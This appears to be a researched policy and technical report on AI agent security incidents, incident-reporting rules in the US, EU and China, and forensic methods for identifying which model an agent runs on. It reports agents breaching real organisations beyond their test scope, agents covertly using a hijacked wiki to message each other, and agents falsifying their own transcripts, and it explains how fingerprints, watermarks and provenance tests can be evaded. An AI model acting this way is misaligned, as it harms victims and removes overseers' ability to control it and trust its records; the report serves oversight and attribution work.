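Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, according to *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, 2026). The disclosure came three to four months after the earliest tests and nine days after OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face. Anthropic later told the Australian inquiry that it had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar breach of an Australian government site.

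There is less evidence about Google. bzh.life's *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії* (2026), a Ukrainian-language news item about the Medicare case, mentions that Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems during a cybersecurity test in May 2026. It calls this the first known case of its kind, which is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's tests in April. KQED had noted in late July that Google had disclosed no such event, so if the item is right, at least seven weeks passed between the test and its disclosure. It is unclear who first noticed the intrusion or when a government learned of it.

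Outside researchers discovered one of OpenAI's cases. In the spring of 2026, the company's agents took over a dormant German-language wiki and used it for two months to pass messages to each other, leaving about 18,000 posts. OpenAI confirmed this on 5 September, after Reuters reported it. According to Fortune (2026), unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone. It has since filed an incident report with the European Commission, but TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* reports that the Commission will not say when it received the report.

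### Incidents that nobody has reported

These delays come only from incidents that somebody found and made public. Undiscovered intrusions are missing, though some may already have lasted longer than any delay in the figures. Luck played a part in several discoveries. Hugging Face was able to detect and analyse an attack by AI agents, and researchers found the wiki by chance. The Medicare case was discovered only because another incident had prompted OpenAI to search old records.

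The number of known incidents also depends on how hard a developer searches, so a company that searches less might look safer. OpenAI is reviewing its agents' testing as far back as November 2025, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day, and by early October it had told more than 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents.

In July KQED warned that silence from Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Chinese developers did not necessarily mean they had had no incidents. By mid-September, The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* listed Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI among the companies that had reported similar incidents months after the fact. This gap in disclosure matters more for a channel between Washington and Beijing than how any one company ranks, because most of the detailed cases are American.

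### How a firm's knowledge reaches its government

In July, no general US law required companies to tell the federal government what they knew about AI incidents, though they could do so voluntarily. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 9 September that Congress had passed no law on what counts as an incident, how companies should report one or who should investigate. A week later, when OpenAI published its disclosure framework, it said it was working on ways to report safety and security incidents to the US government, according to The Indian Express.

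Reports under US state law go first to a state government. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) notes that the information may then stay with an agency that has little power to act on it, and that some states restrict sharing what companies tell them about their internal use of models. California's law allows the state to pass incident reports to the federal government but does not require it to. A developer could therefore comply with California's law without its report reaching the federal officials who would notify China.

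OpenAI's voluntary framework is mainly for informing the public. *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* came with six reports, one of which concerned behaviour from October 2025, about eleven months earlier. According to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*, the company aims to publish reports on simple cases within six business days and on those needing minor investigation within twelve. Complex cases, including those that may require notifying outsiders, have no fixed deadline. A break-in at a foreign government agency would probably count as complex.

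### What the reporting rules require

The four sets of rules in the table differ in whether they apply to the developer of a model or to the operator of the network where an incident happens. This difference matters as much as the length of the deadline.

| Rule | What starts the clock | Deadline | Recipient | Is suspicion enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | The developer discovers a critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Governor's Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, a law enforcement or public safety agency | The law refers to discovery and does not mention suspicion |
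| New York, RAISE Act | The developer determines that an incident has occurred, according to the governor's announcement | 72 hours | New York State | The 2025 bill accepted a reasonable belief; the governor's announcement refers to a determination |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose models | The developer becomes aware that its model was involved | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | European AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Yes, if the developer thinks it reasonably likely that its model caused the harm |
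| China, cybersecurity incident reporting measures | A network operator discovers a sufficiently serious incident on its own network | 1 hour for critical infrastructure; 4 hours for most other operators | Sector regulator and police for critical infrastructure; provincial cyberspace office for most others | The operator need not know the cause when it first reports |

SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, defines four categories of critical safety incident, and New York and Illinois use the same definition in their own laws. Arnold and Llerena explain that three of the categories require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to mass casualties or more than a billion dollars in damage. They recommend that reporting laws cover model theft even when nobody has been harmed, which these laws do not.

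The fourth category covers a model that deceives its developer to escape the developer's controls. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it and show a materially greater risk of catastrophe. KQED reported that the law excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running, but Arnold and Llerena consider this less certain. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking in a closed environment, and the design did not include an attack on a real company. Arnold and Llerena have stronger doubts that the incident showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Their reading fits the wording of the law better, and it leaves uncertain whether OpenAI had to report. The Medicare breach would be even harder to fit into the definition, because it injured nobody and involved no obvious attempt to deceive OpenAI.

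Arnold and Llerena object that under such a definition a developer has to report only once it knows the answers, when the purpose of a report is to help the authorities find them. They propose basing reporting requirements on whether an event would change what the government or the public believes about a risk, with a short notice first and details later in urgent cases. A broader duty would cost companies more and produce reports of minor events. To limit the cost, they suggest periodic reports for less urgent incidents.

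New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026), so it could not have applied to any of the summer's incidents. Its deadline is much shorter than California's, but the two laws share a definition, so New York's would not cover an incident that falls outside it either.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay", as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The Commission has said that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. In November 2025 it published a template showing what to include, described in Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025). The voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI has signed,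 gives developers two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

Under the code, a developer's reporting deadline depends on attribution, because it runs from when the developer becomes aware that its own model was involved. OpenAI knew of the attack on Hugging Face by 17 July but did not connect it to its models until 20 July. If the code applied to that attack, the report would have been due on 25 July, five days after OpenAI made the connection, however long that had taken. A developer that never investigates may therefore never face a deadline. For the Medicare breach, a five-day deadline running from 12 August would have expired on 17 August, 24 days before OpenAI wrote to Australia.

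The code may not have covered either case. TNW notes that the AI Act's reporting duty begins when a developer places a model on the market, and the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack was never released. There is also no clear deadline for reporting misbehaviour without measurable harm, as in the German wiki case. These gaps have had financial consequences since August, when the Commission gained the power to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

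China's measures, in force since November 2025, have the shortest deadlines and require the least knowledge of the cause. An operator that cannot yet explain an incident can report the basic facts and add the rest later. The duty falls on whoever runs the affected network, so the Chinese government should learn quickly when someone detects an AI agent inside a Chinese power company. But if a Chinese developer's agent broke into a foreign company, the measures would clearly apply only if the developer's own network had also suffered an incident. Operators also can't report an incident until they notice it, and Services Australia never noticed the Medicare breach.

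### Domestic reporting before a bilateral channel

Paul Triolo, a specialist in China and technology policy at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that each government would first have to require its own major AI companies to report serious incidents to it. The two governments would then need to agree how serious an incident must be before one warns the other. He expects one trigger to be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. The incident channel would also need technical staff, who could work in existing AI safety institutions or new regulatory bodies.

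A government could use the channel without such laws whenever a company volunteered information, as OpenAI did when it briefed officials about the Hugging Face attack. But OpenAI announced its role in that attack one day after discovering it, so a notice to a foreign government would have arrived only a few hours before the public announcement. The channel would be more useful for incidents that a company has not made public, which voluntary reporting is most likely to miss.

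If the Medicare portal had belonged to a health authority in China, and its staff had also failed to notice the break-in, China's four-hour deadline would not have started. OpenAI would have known by 12 August, but no general federal law would have required it to tell the US government. On the timetable it followed in Australia, it would have written to the Chinese authority on 10 September. For those 29 days, only OpenAI's employees could have warned the Chinese government.

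## Identifying a model from its answers

OpenAI recognised its own models in the Hugging Face attack from matching credentials and a server name, not from anything distinctive in how they wrote or acted. But when an agent runs on rented computers under a false name, its text and actions may be the only evidence of which model it is.

A black-box test uses only a model's answers, without access to its weights. Some black-box tests need a working agent that will answer new questions. Others can be run on logs, which makes them useful after an incident, when the operator may have shut the agent down or may refuse to let anyone question it.

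| Method | What the investigator needs | Does it work on logs alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen questions and a classifier | A working agent, and answers from each candidate model | Rarely, because the logs seldom contain the right questions |
| Statistical comparison with a known model | Many answers from the agent and from the known model to the same prompts | Only if the logs hold enough prompts and answers |
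| Planted fingerprint | A working agent and the developer's secret question | No |
| Signature in the output probabilities | The probabilities behind an answer, and some numbers from the model's last layers | Yes, if somebody saved the probabilities |
| Watermark | Enough unedited text and the developer's key | Yes |
| Patterns in an agent's actions | Detailed logs, and similar logs from each candidate model | Yes |

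Asking a model for its name is an unreliable way to identify it. Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024), in *LLMmap*, found only one model that could give its exact version. Several named another company or its product. Microsoft's Phi-3-mini answered that it was GPT-4, and Qwen2-7B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, named DeepMind. They think this usually happens because developers trained the models on other models' outputs, mostly OpenAI's. An operator can also instruct a model to give a false name, so an agent's account of its origin is weak evidence of which country it comes from.

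### Questions that tell models apart

LLMmap relies on natural fingerprints, which are habits that nobody planted in the model. A useful question draws different answers from different models, but similar answers from the same model whatever instructions its operator has given it. The researchers collected about 50 candidate questions and used a search procedure to choose eight that worked well together. The candidates included questions about who created the model, questions that mixed several languages, and ethical questions such as whether racism is wrong. They also included harmful requests, because models refuse these in characteristic words.

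A program then turns each question and answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and a small neural network, the classifier, learns which patterns belong to which model. To collect training data, the researchers ran each of 42 models in simulated applications under 75 combinations of randomness settings, surrounding software and system prompts (an operator's standing instructions to a model). They tested the classifier on combinations left out of the training data.

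The classifier named the right model 95.3% of the time with all eight questions and about 90% of the time with three. It did worst on Meta's Llama-3-70B-Instruct, at about 85%, mainly because it confused that model with a version that another company, Abacus.AI, had trained further. If the two companies had been in different countries, the mistake could have sent an inquiry to the wrong government.

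Those figures assume that the right model is among the 42. A more flexible version of the tool uses a database with a numerical profile of each model, so investigators can add new models without retraining the classifier. When the researchers left a model out of the training but added its profile to the database, the tool identified it 81.2% of the time. When a model was missing from both, an extra step detected that it was unlisted with an accuracy of just over 82%.

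An operator who expects such a test can resist it by detecting and replacing the model's answers. When the researchers did this for two kinds of question, accuracy fell by more than half. The investigator can respond by switching to other kinds of question, which brought accuracy back to near its original level in the researchers' test.

More recent work suggests that 95% is too optimistic for services in ordinary use. Li, Zhang and Meng (2026), in *AdaptPrint*, hid 12 models behind 18 system prompts, many of them long instructions from public software projects, and tried to pick each model out of 27 candidates. LLMmap was right only 36.6% of the time when its reference answers came from a single general prompt. It reached 57.4% with references from the other prompts, but with only 12 candidates to choose from. Safety software would also block many of LLMmap's questions. One detector flagged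 four of the eight as attempts to bypass the model's safeguards, and an off-topic filter rejected 133 of 144 queries.

AdaptPrint uses questions about whatever the service is for, such as shopping or medical advice, so they look like ordinary use. The investigator asks the service and every candidate model the same question and compares their answers. Each candidate also tries to continue the service's answer from partway through, and then the service and the candidates answer a follow-up question. The match is the candidate whose text is closest to the service's in meaning and wording. This method identified the right model 80.6% of the time and ranked it among the top five 92.1% of the time. It often missed Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5, whose long answers made the overlap in wording look small.

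These methods suit chatbots better than agents, which may write little prose and mostly send commands to other software. *AgentTrace* (Zhao, Wu and Zhang, 2026) identifies an agent from the mistakes it makes with its tools. Models handle text in chunks called tokens, and model families divide text differently. The investigator asks the agent to copy an awkward string of characters exactly into a tool's input. A model whose tokens divide the string badly may add a stray space, so the tool rejects the input and the agent tries again. The first error helps to separate model families, and the order in which the agent tries different repairs helps to separate models that divide text the same way.

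Zhao and colleagues tested AgentTrace on GPT-4o and five open-weight models instructed to pose as GPT-4o. It identified the right model 96.0% of the time with 50 test strings, 92.8% with ten and 65.2% with one, while a classifier based on writing style was right 29.6% of the time. The 96.0% is the best recent figure for a live agent, but the method had to choose among only six models, all from 2024. The researchers also assumed that the software around the model stayed the same, which would not be true of an attacker who writes their own agent software.

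### Comparison with a known model

Investigators sometimes suspect a particular model and want to check it. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat this as a problem of deciding whether two samples come from the same source. The investigator sends the same prompts to the unknown service and to a known copy of the suspected model, and collects several answers from each. The similarity of two answers to the same prompt is the number of positions at which they have the same token. The test then computes:

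distance = average similarity within the known model's answers + average similarity within the unknown service's answers − 2 × average similarity between the two sets

If both sets come from the same model, answers from different sets should be about as alike as answers from the same set, and the distance should be close to zero. To check whether a distance could be due to chance, the investigator can pool the answers, split them at random into two sets many times, and count how often the distance is at least as large as the original.

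Gao and colleagues tested whether two models were the same by comparing their answers to 25 Wikipedia prompts in five languages, with about ten answers to each prompt. They set the threshold so that the test would wrongly declare identical models different 5% of the time. At that setting, it detected a median of 77.4% of cases in which they had compressed or watermarked the model. In a comparison of 13 models, it detected every swap of one model for another except within Meta's Llama family, where it detected about three-quarters in the examples they give. They also found that 11 of 31 commercial services offering Llama models in the summer of 2024 gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights. Each check cost less than a dollar.

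The test is so sensitive to small changes that it can mislead an incident investigation. If an attacker compresses a stolen or downloaded model to run on cheaper computers, it is still the same model for most purposes, but the test may find a difference. Gao and colleagues trained a Llama model further with one pass through a small set of computer code, and the test detected the change more than half the time, even in answers about Wikipedia articles. A developer could therefore honestly report that the attacker's model does not match its own, even though the attacker was using an altered copy. Finding no difference is also inconclusive, since the test misses some altered models.

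Model equality testing is a poor way to identify a model from a long list of candidates. When Li and colleagues used it to choose among 27 candidates, it was right 7.5% of the time, about twice the rate of guessing, because many candidates received the same score. It did better in *Beyond QA Matching* (Zeng, Chen and Wu, 2026), which tried to trace 22 altered models to their originals. The test ranked the right original first in 14 cases, compared with five for LLMmap.

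*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) describes an audit that used both methods on companies reselling access to well-known models. At one reseller, the answers sold as GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 differed statistically from those of the official models on two sets of test questions. An attacker who buys access from such a reseller may not know which model they are using, so their invoices and settings files could name the wrong model even if investigators seize them intact.

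### Planted fingerprints

Before releasing a model, a developer can train it to give a set answer to a secret question that ordinary users would never ask, and later put that question to a suspect agent. If the answer is strange enough, an unrelated model will almost never give it by chance. Pasquini and colleagues describe two such schemes, one by Xu and colleagues and one by Russinovich and Salem, both designed to let owners detect unauthorised use of their models.

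Once a developer has used a planted question as evidence, other people know it. An operator could then block it, and anyone could train a different model to give the same answer, which would make the developer look responsible. A developer that plants several questions can keep some in reserve.

The planted answer may not survive further training, which changes the model's weights, and an operator who suspects a fingerprint may try to remove it. There is no general survival rate, because survival depends on how the developer planted the answer and how much the model has changed since. A rate measured on one model after light training is a poor guide to whether a fingerprint will survive deliberate removal attempts on another. Zeng and colleagues cite recent work on fingerprints that resist merging, which combines the weights of several models.

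Planting more questions helps less than it might seem, because further training acts on all the answers at once and may erase them together. Suppose, for illustration, that a developer plants ten questions and each answer has a 30% chance of surviving. If those chances were independent, at least one answer would survive about 97% of the time, but if the answers tend to disappear together, the real chance is lower. A correct reply to a secret question is therefore much stronger evidence than a wrong one, which may come from an unrelated model or from an altered copy of the developer's own.

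### Signatures in the output probabilities

Before choosing each token, a model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) shows that these probabilities identify the model. Near the end of its calculation, the model scales an internal vector, which is a list of numbers, to a fixed length. This places the vector on a high-dimensional sphere. The last layer then stretches, rotates and shifts that sphere into an ellipse whose shape depends on the model's weights. The logarithms of the probabilities always lie on the surface of this ellipse.

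The model's last steps compute W(γx + β), where x is a list of numbers scaled to length 1, and W, γ and β are part of the weights. An investigator who has W, γ and β can work backwards from the probabilities to x and check whether its length is 1. The investigator needs the probabilities for only one token and does not need the question the model was answering.

Finlayson and colleagues tested this on four open-weight models, including Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 8B. Outputs were always closest to the ellipse of the model that produced them, by several orders of magnitude. The check also distinguished the final version of one model, Olmo 2, from a version saved slightly earlier in training. The researchers report distances rather than error rates, and four models are too few to measure how often a false match would occur among hundreds, although in theory false matches should be extremely rare.

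The signature is also hard to fake. An attacker would have to collect a huge number of outputs to reconstruct an ellipse from outside. Finlayson and colleagues estimate that this would cost more than $16 million for a model with 70 billion weights, assuming access cost about as much as it does for GPT-4 Turbo. The calculation would take thousands of years with the method they tried. They suggest that the law could require developers to deposit their ellipses with a trusted third party, who could determine whether a disputed output came from a particular model without seeing the rest of its weights.

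That arrangement would be difficult between rival governments, because anyone who holds the ellipse can produce false probabilities that pass the check. An American developer that gave its ellipse to a Chinese agency would give the agency a way to forge evidence against the developer, and a Chinese developer would face the same risk with an American agency. Both governments would therefore have to trust whoever held the ellipses.

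A more basic obstacle is that, for most incidents, nobody has the probabilities. A company under attack sees only commands and text. Finlayson and colleagues noted in 2025 that OpenAI was the only major commercial provider that gave customers access to probabilities, and then only for a few models. Any change to the weights or outputs breaks the signature. The method is most useful when the company that ran the model kept the probabilities and later disputes what the model produced.

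### Watermarks

An investigator can look for a watermark in saved text, without the probabilities or a working agent. In the scheme that John Kirchenbauer and colleagues published in 2023, the software uses a secret key and the previous token to divide the vocabulary at random into a favoured list and an unfavoured one. It then makes the favoured tokens slightly more probable. A reader sees nothing unusual, but anyone with the key can recreate the lists and count how many favoured tokens the text contains. The test statistic is:

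z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

Here T is the number of tokens in the text, G is the number of those on the favoured list, and γ is the share of the vocabulary on that list. (This γ is unrelated to the one in the ellipse calculation.) The numerator is the number of favoured tokens beyond what chance would produce, and the denominator is the typical size of a chance fluctuation. With a threshold of 4, the test would wrongly flag about three in 100,000 ordinary texts as watermarked.

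An invented example shows how the test works and why it can fail on short texts. Suppose half the vocabulary is on the favoured list and the watermark raises the share of favoured tokens in the model's writing to 70%. A text of 200 tokens would then have about 140 favoured tokens, compared with 100 expected by chance, so z is 5.7 and the watermark is clear. A text of 20 tokens would have about 14, compared with 10 expected by chance, so z is only 1.8, and about 6% of unwatermarked texts of that length would have at least 14.

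Editing weakens the signal quickly because each token determines the lists for the next one. If somebody replaces 50 separate tokens in the 200-token text, the signal disappears from those 50 and from the token after each one. The text would then have about 120 favoured tokens, and z drops to 2.8. The signal can also be weak in computer code, where the rules of the programming language or the name of an existing file often dictate the next token, whichever list it is on. If only 40 of 200 tokens are free choices, the expected number of favoured tokens is 108 and z is 1.1.

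Watermarks are weakest in code and commands, which make up most of what agents write and are the text an incident is most likely to leave behind. Zhao and colleagues add that a watermark can interfere with an agent's work, because changing the token probabilities can break the exact format that a tool requires. This gives developers a reason to leave watermarks out of agents. Someone who runs open weights on their own computers can also skip the watermarking step, unless the developer has trained the model to produce the watermark without it.

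### Records of an agent's actions

Even without a watermark, the order and timing of an agent's actions may identify its model. In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) had 14 models carry out tasks on Wikipedia and Amazon while a small program in each page recorded clicks, scrolling, keystrokes and the pauses between them. A classifier then predicted the model from this record. Its F1 score, which falls when it misses a model's sessions or attributes other models' sessions to that model, ranged from 45% to 96% across models and sets of tasks. Guessing would give about 7%.

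Those scores depended heavily on the software that connects the model to the browser. When Lugoloobi and colleagues trained the classifier on one such program and tested it on another, its scores fell almost to chance. Training on records from both programs brought the average score back to between 0.74 and 0.81. An investigator would therefore need records of each candidate model working through the attacker's software, or something close to it. Random delays between actions also lowered the classifier's scores, but training on delayed records largely restored them.

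*Agent trajectories as programs* (2026) gives similar evidence for programming agents. It uses public archives of agents' attempts to fix software problems, so the researchers did not have to question any agent. A classifier picked the right agent 85.7% of the time, compared with 11.1% for guessing. Neither study establishes how well the approach would work on a real intrusion, where the task is unfamiliar and the attacker is trying to hide.

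Some traces reveal the agent program but not the model it runs on. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) describes recognising web agents by how they set up encrypted connections, the headers they send with each request and how they use a page. The researchers ran three open-source agent programs on the same model, GPT-5.4-mini, to tell the programs apart. Such a match could help trace an operator's tools, but any operator can connect the same program to a different model.

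A classifier trained on action records would probably not have solved the Hugging Face case, because nobody outside OpenAI had records of the unreleased prototype's behaviour for comparison. At best, an outside investigator could have found that the intruder matched no known model, and classifiers are poor at detecting this. Lugoloobi and colleagues found that ByteDance's Seed-2.0-Lite was the easiest model to recognise when it was on the list of known models, but among the hardest to flag as unknown when they left it off. On three of the four sets of tasks, the classifier did worse than guessing.

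An investigator also has to ask who made the log. Wijk and colleagues found that OpenAI's agents had falsified parts of some of their own transcripts, so records from the victim's systems may be more reliable evidence than records the agent could alter.

### What a match is worth

Most matches can be wrong even when the test is accurate. This would happen if a test recognised the right model 95% of the time, wrongly matched 1% of other models, and was used to compare an unknown agent with 500 candidates, one at a time. This assumes the investigator has no reason to favour any candidate. The two percentages are invented, but similar to the better published results.

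If the investigator tests all 500, the right model will produce a match 95% of the time. The other 499 will produce about five false matches between them, because 1% of 499 is 4.99. The chance that any particular match is right is:

0.95 / (0.95 + 4.99) = 16%

An official who hears only that the test is 95% accurate might accuse a foreign developer on evidence that is wrong five times in six.

A second test of the same quality makes a match much more reliable, provided that its errors are independent of the first test's. The right model passes both tests about 90% of the time (0.95 × 0.95). Each wrong model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of passing both, so the expected number of false matches falls from 4.99 to about 0.05. A model that matches on both tests then has about a 95% chance of being the right one (0.9025 / (0.9025 + 0.0499)).

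Two tests of a model's wording are unlikely to be independent. Models from one family often answer alike, and a model trained on another's outputs may have picked up its style, so the same wrong candidate could pass both tests. If the second test repeated half of the first test's false matches, a double match would have only about a 27% chance of being right. The operator's payment records or model files on a seized server might be a better second source of evidence.

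Other evidence can also shorten the list of candidate models before testing. If the attacker's account records leave only five plausible models, a single match from the same test is right about 96% of the time.

Published error rates are themselves uncertain. *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage* (2026) reports on a test that looks for related models by comparing how many tokens different services count in the same prompts. The test was perfect on the cases used to develop it. The researchers then fixed its thresholds and tried it on held-back cases, where it gave a usable result for only half and recognised only half of the eligible related pairs. Small errors in the false-match rate matter most when the list of candidates is long. If the test in the example wrongly matched 5% of other models instead of 1%, a match among 500 candidates would be right less than 4% of the time.

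The calculation also assumes that the right model is on the list. If there is a 50% chance that it isn't, because the model is secret or too new, a single match in the original example is right only about 9% of the time. Developers could reduce this uncertainty by checking a victim's logs against their own unreleased models, which outside investigators cannot do.

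## Fine-tuned, merged and distilled models

An attacker can download a model and alter it before using it, so investigators may not have the exact model on their list of candidates. They can still try to find out which published model it descends from. Altered models will probably be the most common hard case, because attackers don't have to steal open weights, altering a model costs far less than training one, and the publisher has no record of what people do with their copies. For one experiment in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) collected 483 altered models from Hugging Face, choosing the most popular ones that fitted on their computers.

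### Ways of altering a model

Fine-tuning continues a finished model's training on new material. It can teach the model a language or a specialist subject, or make it stop refusing requests. Merging combines several models, either by averaging the weights of models with the same structure or by training one model to imitate the combined output of several. Pruning removes parts of a model. It can set individual weights to zero, which leaves the structure intact, or cut out whole layers, which makes the model smaller. Compression stores each weight with fewer digits so that the model can run on cheaper computers.

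Someone who wants to hide a model's origin can also reorder its hidden units, the small calculating elements inside each layer. If they reorder the connected weights to match, the file changes but the model's answers stay the same.

### Comparing weights and internal states

An investigator who has both models' weights can compare them directly using cosine similarity, which is 1 if two lists of numbers point in the same direction and close to 0 if they are unrelated. *HuRef* relies on the observation that the direction of a model's weights changes very little after its main training. *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025) explains that the method combines the weights into quantities that stay the same when somebody reorders the hidden units, then compares those quantities.

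Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *REEF*, compared what happens inside the models when they read the same text. They gave each model 200 samples from a question-answering test and recorded the internal numbers at one layer. For each model, they then worked out how similar its internal states were for every pair of samples, and compared these patterns between models:

similarity = HSIC(X, Y) / √(HSIC(X, X) × HSIC(Y, Y))

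X and Y are the two models' activations, and HSIC measures how strongly their patterns vary together. The score runs from 0 to 1. Because the method compares relations between samples, the models can differ in the number and order of their hidden units.

The table gives some of the scores from Zhang and colleagues' tests. Each one compares an altered model with one of its ancestors.

| Alteration | Weights compared directly | HuRef's method | REEF |
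|---|---|---|---|
| Light further training (5 million tokens) | 0.998 | 0.995 | 0.995 |
| Heavy further training (700 billion tokens) | 0.010 | 0.226 | 0.996 |
| Setting individual weights to zero | 0.962 | 0.947 | 0.999 |
| Cutting out whole parts, then training again | 0.000 | 0.351 | 0.968 |
| Combining the weights of three models | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.953 |
| Imitating the outputs of several models (compared with one that supplied only outputs) | 0.000 | 0.101 | 0.620 |
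| Reordering the hidden units | 0.000 | 0.192 | 1.000 |

HuRef's method worked after light further training, but its score fell to about 0.5 for a model trained on another 13 billion tokens. REEF performed much better, and it also recognised a version of Meta's Llama 2 compressed to four bits per weight.

REEF's scores are convincing only if unrelated models score much lower. Zhang and colleagues found an average of 0.24 for unrelated models, but *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) reports an average REEF score of 0.718 for unrelated pairs among 14 models from seven families, with every pair above 0.5. Against that baseline, the 0.620 in the table is no evidence of descent, although Zhang and colleagues counted it as a success. Their three scores for Fusechat, another model of the same type, match their scores for three pruned models to four decimal places, which looks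 like a copying error.

When Zeng and colleagues reran REEF on their 22 altered models, it ranked the right original first in 15 cases and among the top three in 21. Model equality testing, which needs only the models' answers, had ranked the right original first in 14 cases, so access to the models' internals helped REEF surprisingly little. *AttnDiff* (2026) applies the same similarity score to attention patterns, which show how strongly a model connects the words it reads. None of these scores measures how likely such a match would be between unrelated models.

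### Testing whether two models are independent

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) tests the null hypothesis that two models began training from independently chosen random weights. The test gives a p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the null hypothesis is true. Models with independently chosen starting weights count as independent even if they learned from the same data, or if one learned from the other's answers.

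Chance at the start of training largely decides which hidden unit takes on which role. In a fine-tuned copy, the 500th unit of a layer still resembles the 500th unit in the original. In an independently trained model, the closest match to that unit could be anywhere in the layer. The test pairs up the units of the two models by similarity and calculates:

r = 1 − 6Σd² / (h(h² − 1))

Here h is the number of units in the layer and d is the difference in position between a unit and its partner. If every unit pairs with the one in the same position, r is 1, and if the pairs are random, r is close to 0. The researchers convert r to a p-value for each layer and then combine the layers.

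The test covered 21 models with the structure of Llama 7B, which form 210 pairs, 69 of them related. For all 69, the p-values were too small for a computer to store in the usual format. One of the related models had gone through 750 billion tokens of further training, more than a third of the amount used to train Llama 2. The test also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, was related to Llama 2. It did not flag two models trained on the same data from different starting weights as related, which matters because rival firms often train on much the same public text.

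Reordering the hidden units defeats this version of the test, so Zhu and colleagues made a second one. Each unit in these models has two sets of incoming weights, which anyone reordering the units must move together. The test pairs the two models' units once using each set and checks whether the pairings agree. It has no mathematical guarantee, but its results on the 141 unrelated pairs were close to what a true p-value would give. It still recognised a Llama 2 derivative whichever of its 32 layers the researchers replaced with a newly trained substitute. It could also show which Llama 3.1 8B layers Meta had reused in Llama 3.2 3B.

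A tiny p-value does not show which of two models came first, or whether both came from a third. Release dates will often settle this. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) tries to infer the direction of descent from the effects of training. Fine-tuning makes a model assign higher probability to the text it was trained on, and the researchers expect later descendants to inherit part of this increase.

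### Testing descent from answers

Investigators will often lack the suspect model's weights, because the attacker's copy is on a computer they cannot reach. Nikolić and colleagues designed their test for this situation. It sends the suspect model and a candidate ancestor the same random prompts and counts how often both give the same next token. It also compares the suspect with unrelated control models to estimate how much agreement to expect by coincidence. For each control, the null hypothesis is that the suspect agrees with the candidate no more often than with that control. The test identifies the candidate as an ancestor only if it rejects all of these hypotheses, with an overall significance level of 5%.

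In an invented example with 3,000 prompts, the suspect agrees with the candidate 50% of the time and with the closest control 45% of the time. A gap that large would arise by chance about once in 19,000 tries, so it easily passes. With 300 prompts, the same gap would arise by chance about once in nine tries, so it would fail.

Across more than 600 models, with 3,000 prompts, 90–95% of the test's claims of descent were right (its precision), and it found 80–90% of the true cases (its recall). More prompts raised recall but lowered precision, because the test began to pick up slight similarities between unrelated models. With only four controls, precision fell to 55% on a set of general-purpose models and below 10% on a more varied set. None of the models had more than 4 billion weights, so it is uncertain how well the test would work on the largest open models.

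The 5% level limits errors from the choice of prompts, but not the risk that a candidate resembles the suspect for some reason other than descent. Zhu and colleagues found that Code Llama, which Meta made from Llama 2, gave answers less similar to Llama 2's than two independently trained models did. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) makes the related criticism that methods which pick the single most similar candidate lack rigorous statistical guarantees.

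Nikolić and colleagues also assumed that whoever altered the model was not trying to evade the test. *Stemma* (2026), another test based on a model's answers, makes the same assumption, which may not hold for criminals. But many attackers will use a model that somebody else altered for ordinary reasons, and won't know that investigators could trace it.

### Traces of the training order

Models memorize text from late in their training slightly better than text from early on. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses this to test whether a model descends from a particular training run. The null hypothesis is that the suspect model is independent of the developer's training run, and the test statistic is the correlation between the probability the suspect model assigns to each training example and that example's position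 in the training order. Developers usually shuffle their training data, so the order is random and an independent model's probabilities should not correlate with it.

The correlation is tiny, between about 0.001 and 0.1, but it shows up clearly over enough examples. Kuditipudi and colleagues tested more than 40 fine-tuned versions of Pythia and OLMo, two families of models with public training data. The p-value was at most one in 100 million for all but six. Three of the exceptions were small models that further training had made much worse at predicting ordinary text. The method can also work when a service returns only text and no probabilities. The test also showed that one widely studied Pythia model had probably been trained on a different dataset from the one in its documentation.

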